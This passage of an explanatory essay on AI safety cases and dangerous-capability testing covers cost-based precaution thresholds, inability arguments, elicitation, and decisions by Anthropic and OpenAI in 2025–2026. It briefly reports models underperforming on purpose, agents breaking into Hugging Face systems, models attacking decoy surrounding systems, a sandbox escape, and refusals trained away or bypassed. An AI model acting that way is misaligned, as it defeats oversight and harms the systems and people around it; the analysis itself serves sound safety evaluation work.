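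*L* is the average damage if the model has the ability, which may be much less than the damage from the worst imaginable disaster. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Take a disaster that would cost $100 billion and precautions that cost $50 million. If the ability made the disaster certain, the threshold would be 0.05%. If it added only a 1% chance of disaster, *L* would be $1 billion and the threshold 5%. If the precautions also prevented only half the damage, the threshold would rise to 10%. People who agree about what a model can do may therefore still disagree about precautions, because they expect different numbers of attackers to use it or the precautions to work more or less well.

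*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators set lower probability limits for more severe harms, as aviation authorities do. The International Civil Aviation Organization grades risks on five levels of likelihood and five of severity, so it can accept a likelihood for a minor fault that it would reject for a catastrophic one. The formula gives the same result, since a larger L lowers the threshold.

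### What a buyer needs to know

A buyer usually risks more by overestimating a model than by underestimating it. Suppose a firm wants a model to process invoices that nobody will check. Each correct invoice saves $2 and each wrong one costs $98. If *s* is the model's success rate, the firm gains only when 2s is greater than 98(1 − s), so s must be above 98%. To show this with 95% confidence, the firm would need to see 149 correct invoices in a row. Until it has such evidence, it should assume that the model isn't good enough.

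The same score can justify treating a model as capable for one decision and incapable for another. If a model writes a working attack five times in 100, an official should treat it as capable, because an attacker who can easily try again may find it very useful. A firm should turn down a model that gets only five invoices in 100 right. These conclusions are consistent because the official is worried about even one successful attack, while the firm is worried about every invoice the model gets wrong.

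Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which that company may change without notice. The test on the 149 invoices is evidence about the model version that processed them, so the firm should repeat it after an update.

### The premises of an inability argument

Developers can use a *safety case* to give their reasons for releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues report that six British industries use them. The simplest argument a safety case can make is an *inability argument*, which claims that the system couldn't cause a given harm even without restrictions. A *control argument* claims that safeguards would prevent the harm, and a *trustworthiness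 argument* claims that the system could cause the harm but won't. In Clymer and colleagues' analogy, a diamond may be safe from someone because that person is an infant, is in jail, or doesn't steal.

An inability argument has six premises, any of which can be false. Several concern a *red team*, a group of testers who look for ways to misuse the system as an attacker would.

| Premise | How it can fail |
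|---|---|
| The red team has identified ways in which the system could cause the harm | Nobody thought of the way that works |
| A system that fails certain safe "proxy tasks" can't carry out any of them | An attacker can get round the step that the proxy task tests |
| The system fails the proxy tasks even after *fine-tuning*, or further training, on them | The testers made too few attempts or scored them wrongly |
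| Fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the system had it | The examples were too few, or taught a method that doesn't suit the system |
| The system will go on failing for as long as it is in use | It learns from its users, or someone trains it further |
| The red team is about as good as real attackers at finding ways to cause harm | The attackers have more time, money or expertise |

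Proxy tasks are necessary because nobody can safely ask a model to cause a real disaster. In one scenario, an AI system survives on the internet by earning money and copying itself. Clymer and colleagues give an example of a proxy task for this scenario, which is setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. A model that fails to open the account might still earn money in other ways, so its failure supports the inability argument only if those ways are at least as hard.

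The premise that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability is a claim about the test's detection rate. Clymer and colleagues call fine-tuning on human demonstrations the current gold standard, but admit that researchers don't yet understand well when it works. This gap is serious because the conclusion needs all six premises. If each is 95% likely to be true and they are independent, the chance that they all hold is about 74%. The remaining 26% is the probability that the argument fails to show that the model is safe, not the probability that the model is dangerous.

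Developers can strengthen the argument with a *margin of safety* by showing that the system also fails much easier versions of the task. A somewhat better prompt or harness then wouldn't make it dangerous. GPT-2's margin is so large that hardly anyone would doubt the conclusion. But Clymer and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working as models improve, since a system that could do half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

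### A template for cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work out an inability argument for cyberattacks. They begin with the easiest harmful scenarios, reasoning that a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. In their example scenario, the model would enable someone with no security expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The proxy tasks for this scenario are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find text hidden in a computer system. To set the pass mark, testers need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises without the model.

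Starting with the easiest scenario is sensible, but it assumes that the same attacks are easy for models and for people. A model that can't operate some program might fail an exercise that an apprentice finds simple, and still be good at spotting flaws in code that experts overlook. Testers can check for this by including a few hard tasks among the easy ones.

The template also lists "defeaters", reasons why the evidence might not support a claim. One is that a developer that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly. Another is that attackers may have better data or techniques than the evaluators. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, and a hostile state may have a private collection of software flaws on which to fine-tune the model. Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders review the choice of tasks. For the second problem, they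 recommend a threshold cautious enough that the model would still be harmless if its performance improved moderately.

They also say that testers should keep revising the prompts, tools, harness and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little improvement. Ideally, testers would continue until no known technique would predictably produce a large gain. This rule is demanding but feasible, and it covers only known techniques. Testers of GPT-3 could have followed it in 2020 and still underestimated the model, because nobody had yet noticed how much it improved when it wrote out its reasoning.

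By 2026 safety cases were an established idea in AI governance, and inability arguments were one of several types of argument used in them. Lee, Zhu and colleagues warn that the methods AI developers have borrowed from aviation and nuclear power don't fit AI well. Aircraft designers specify in advance what each part will do, whereas AI developers find out what a model can do after they have trained it, and a new prompt or harness can change what they find. The researchers therefore want developers to keep updating a safety case as new results come in.

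### Why a developer's result is a lower bound

Under OpenAI's framework, testers should try to find out as much as a determined attacker could, using the model's highest settings, the best available harness, and a version that rarely refuses requests. OpenAI still treats the result of any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

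Outsiders also have far more time than the developer. Suppose each week of one tester's work has an independent 1% chance of uncovering a setup that brings out a hidden ability. In 20 weeks, the developer has an 18% chance of finding it. If outsiders put in 1,000 weeks after the release, they are almost certain to find it. A model might also do badly on purpose, in which case the framework calls for a test method that overcomes this or a cautious upper estimate of the score.

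If only the public version of a model is tested and it refuses to answer a dangerous question, nobody learns whether it could have answered. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers publish results both with and without safeguards. A model that lacks a dangerous ability may be safe even if it never refuses, but one that has the ability and relies on refusals may be safe only behind a monitored interface. It is not safe to release for download, because users can train the refusals away.

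In early 2025 Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely reported test results both with and without safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities only with its safeguards in place, although customers could remove them by fine-tuning the model. Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious users could do with Llama 3.1 405B, but didn't say whether the tested version had safeguards. A reader can't give much weight to that statement without knowing how likely Meta's tests were to detect an uplift. OpenAI did better, with detailed comparisons for its o1 model.

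OpenAI's framework isn't fully consistent with its own warning. If a model's automated test scores stay below levels the company set in advance, its safety advisers may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend nothing further. This is reasonable when scores are far below those levels. But a test score is only a lower bound on the model's capability, so a score just below a level is poor evidence that the capability is also below it.

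### Two precautions in 2025

The policy that Anthropic followed in May 2025 put the burden of proof on the claim that a model lacked a dangerous capability. It required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that the company hadn't yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month with these safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having determined whether the model needed them. They protected the model's weights against theft and limited its help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's Frontier Red Team later explained that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background develop such weapons.

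Anthropic could act quickly because it had begun work on the safeguards earlier. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them, but the company expected that one of the next models might. Preparing early lowers C because the company doesn't have to delay a finished model while it builds the safeguards.

Anthropic also said it had "ruled out" that Claude Opus 4 needed the next level, ASL-4. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company had not publicly defined ASL-4, despite promising in 2023 to do so before its models reached ASL-3. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Even if Anthropic was entitled to change its policy, outsiders can't check a claim that a model is below a threshold they haven't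 seen.

In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and run code. The threshold for "High" capability in biology was the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the system met this threshold, but applied the safeguards for "High" capability anyway. Earlier models had been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could add up to a large one.

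The test results were mixed. On ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, the agent got four right, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it did better than the other models but worse than the median expert. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly speed up the work of people with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could delay those people by months.

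SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, was partway through its tests when the agent stopped making long searches and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning. The agent then scored below o3 on two sets of questions. These low scores probably came from the test setup, so anyone who took them as the limit of the agent's ability would have underestimated it.

In the same document, OpenAI accepts a claim of inability in cybersecurity, where it judged the agent to be below the High threshold. In one test, the models had to break into a simulated retailer's network and steal data. OpenAI ran 30 trials in each condition, and no model succeeded unaided or with a rough plan. Thirty failures alone are compatible with a success rate of up to 9.5%, which would give an attacker a 70% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. The better evidence is that the unaided models found two of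 the servers but then struggled, which suggests they were well short of succeeding.

Fortune (2025) quotes a member of OpenAI's staff who couldn't say for sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without strong safeguards. Under the cost-of-error rule, he didn't need to be sure. In *Risky Business*, the NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also approved of acting before the evidence was definitive. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* objected that OpenAI's security standard was vague and that outsiders couldn't check whether the company had met it. This is a fair criticism of the safeguards, but it doesn't count against the decision to have them. Hong and colleagues' trial of novices that same summer didn't settle whether models help beginners, so OpenAI would still have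 had reason to be cautious a year later.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

The decision about GPT-6 Astra took much less time to test. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level.

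Without waiting for a firmer answer, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and set up monitors to interrupt risky actions during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cites the preliminary evidence about Astra as one reason for strengthening safeguards at every stage of training. The other reason was a separate incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

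These steps fell short of a complete halt. The 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to stop developing a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, though OpenAI also wrote that it expected to revise the framework before then. A partial pause is easier to defend while a company only suspects that a model is at that level. But a company that can delay the formal finding can also delay the stricter rule, so someone outside the development team should decide when suspicion is enough to apply it.

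On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because its training data might have included some of the answers, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In one expert-led test, it escaped from the protective layer of a hardened browser, and in another it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

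A statement in early August that Astra lacked the ability would therefore have been wrong, according to OpenAI's later assessment. The case shows that a developer can sometimes resolve such suspicions quickly, because a few genuine successes are enough to establish an ability. One case can't show how often such suspicions are right.

An inability argument can quickly stop holding. OpenAI judged ChatGPT agent below High in cybersecurity in July 2025, first treated a model as High in February 2026 and placed Astra at Critical in September. Its case for releasing Astra rests on control and trustworthiness rather than inability, as Clymer and colleagues had expected for more powerful models. OpenAI planned to limit access to the most advanced cyber abilities, and it reports that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in tests designed to get round its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

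These arguments also depend on negative results. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very hard tasks and placed decoy targets nearby, to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. How reassuring Astra's result is depends on the number of tests, since even 100 tests without an attempt would be compatible with an underlying rate of 3%.

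### The European code

The European Union has tried to make such testing depend less on each company's own policy. Georgetown University's CSET describes the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Code's chapter on safety and security as a minimum standard of practice. Companies may also show in other ways that they comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding access to a model.

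According to Bowen and colleagues, the Code's second draft addressed the problem of refusals by requiring developers to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards, and to test what the model can do separately from what it is inclined to do. In practice, a developer would have to test a version that doesn't refuse. Bowen and colleagues warned that later drafts might drop this requirement.

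The final chapter also requires independent outside evaluators, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This matters for elicitation because a developer that hopes to find no dangerous ability has a reason to stop looking early. A company is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The second exemption relies partly on similar benchmark scores, which are weak evidence that two models share the same limits, since models with equal scores can solve different tasks.

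### Does precaution ever end?

A critic can object that these rules make inability impossible to prove. Every test gives only a lower bound on ability, someone can always imagine a better harness, and a large enough L makes even a tiny probability count. Companies would then have to treat every new model as dangerous forever. This worry has some support. After releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI took the same precaution in biology for a later model, gpt-5-thinking, again without definitive evidence.

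Precautions also do harm. OpenAI admits that Astra's safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems. If the safeguards delay the repair of a serious flaw, the resulting damage belongs in C.

But the rule only requires a probability below C/L, not zero, and a developer can calculate how high a test's detection rate must be to meet that requirement. With the 0.5% threshold from the first example, the required rate depends on how likely the ability seemed before the test. The last column below gives the number of positive controls (people or models known to have the ability) that would all have to pass to establish that rate with 95% confidence.

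| Probability of the ability before the test | Detection rate needed for a failure to bring it down to 0.5% | Controls that must all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 95.5% | 65 |
| 50% | 99.5% | 595 |

A developer can meet the first of these standards easily and the second with some effort. Most tests cannot meet the third, though two tests that each detect the ability 93% of the time would together meet it if they miss the ability for unrelated reasons. A margin of safety helps by lowering the starting probability. If a model fails even the easy versions of a task, the probability that it can do the full task may fall from 10% to 1%, and a mediocre test of the full task is then enough.

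This reply works less well for the most serious harms. Nobody can run controls on the real task of making a biological weapon, so the measured detection rate applies only to the proxy tasks. If there is a 5% chance that those tasks miss a route an attacker could take, the overall detection rate can't exceed 95%, however many controls pass. A failure then lowers a prior probability of 10% to about 0.55%, still just above the threshold. Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical risk thresholds for a similar reason, since they think numbers would make current methods seem more rigorous than they are.

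Rough numbers are still more useful than phrases such as "cannot rule out", because they show what further evidence would change the decision. People who use them also have to justify L. OpenAI's framework tracks a danger only if someone can describe a plausible way the AI would cause it. Without that requirement, critics could justify any precaution by naming a large enough catastrophe.

A developer can also take precautions in steps. Suppose that monitoring costs 1 and prevents half of a loss of 200, and that withholding the model would cost another 40 and prevent the other half. Monitoring is worth its cost if the probability of the loss is above 1%, but withholding is worth the extra cost only above 40%. At 10%, the developer should release the model and monitor it.

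When a model is close to a threshold, there may be no practical test that is good enough, and the developer then has to keep the precautions. They can be temporary if the developer says in advance what evidence would justify lifting them. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking a safety case after release and to withdraw approval if its premises fail. The same auditors could lift a precaution when better tests show that the model falls well short of the dangerous ability.
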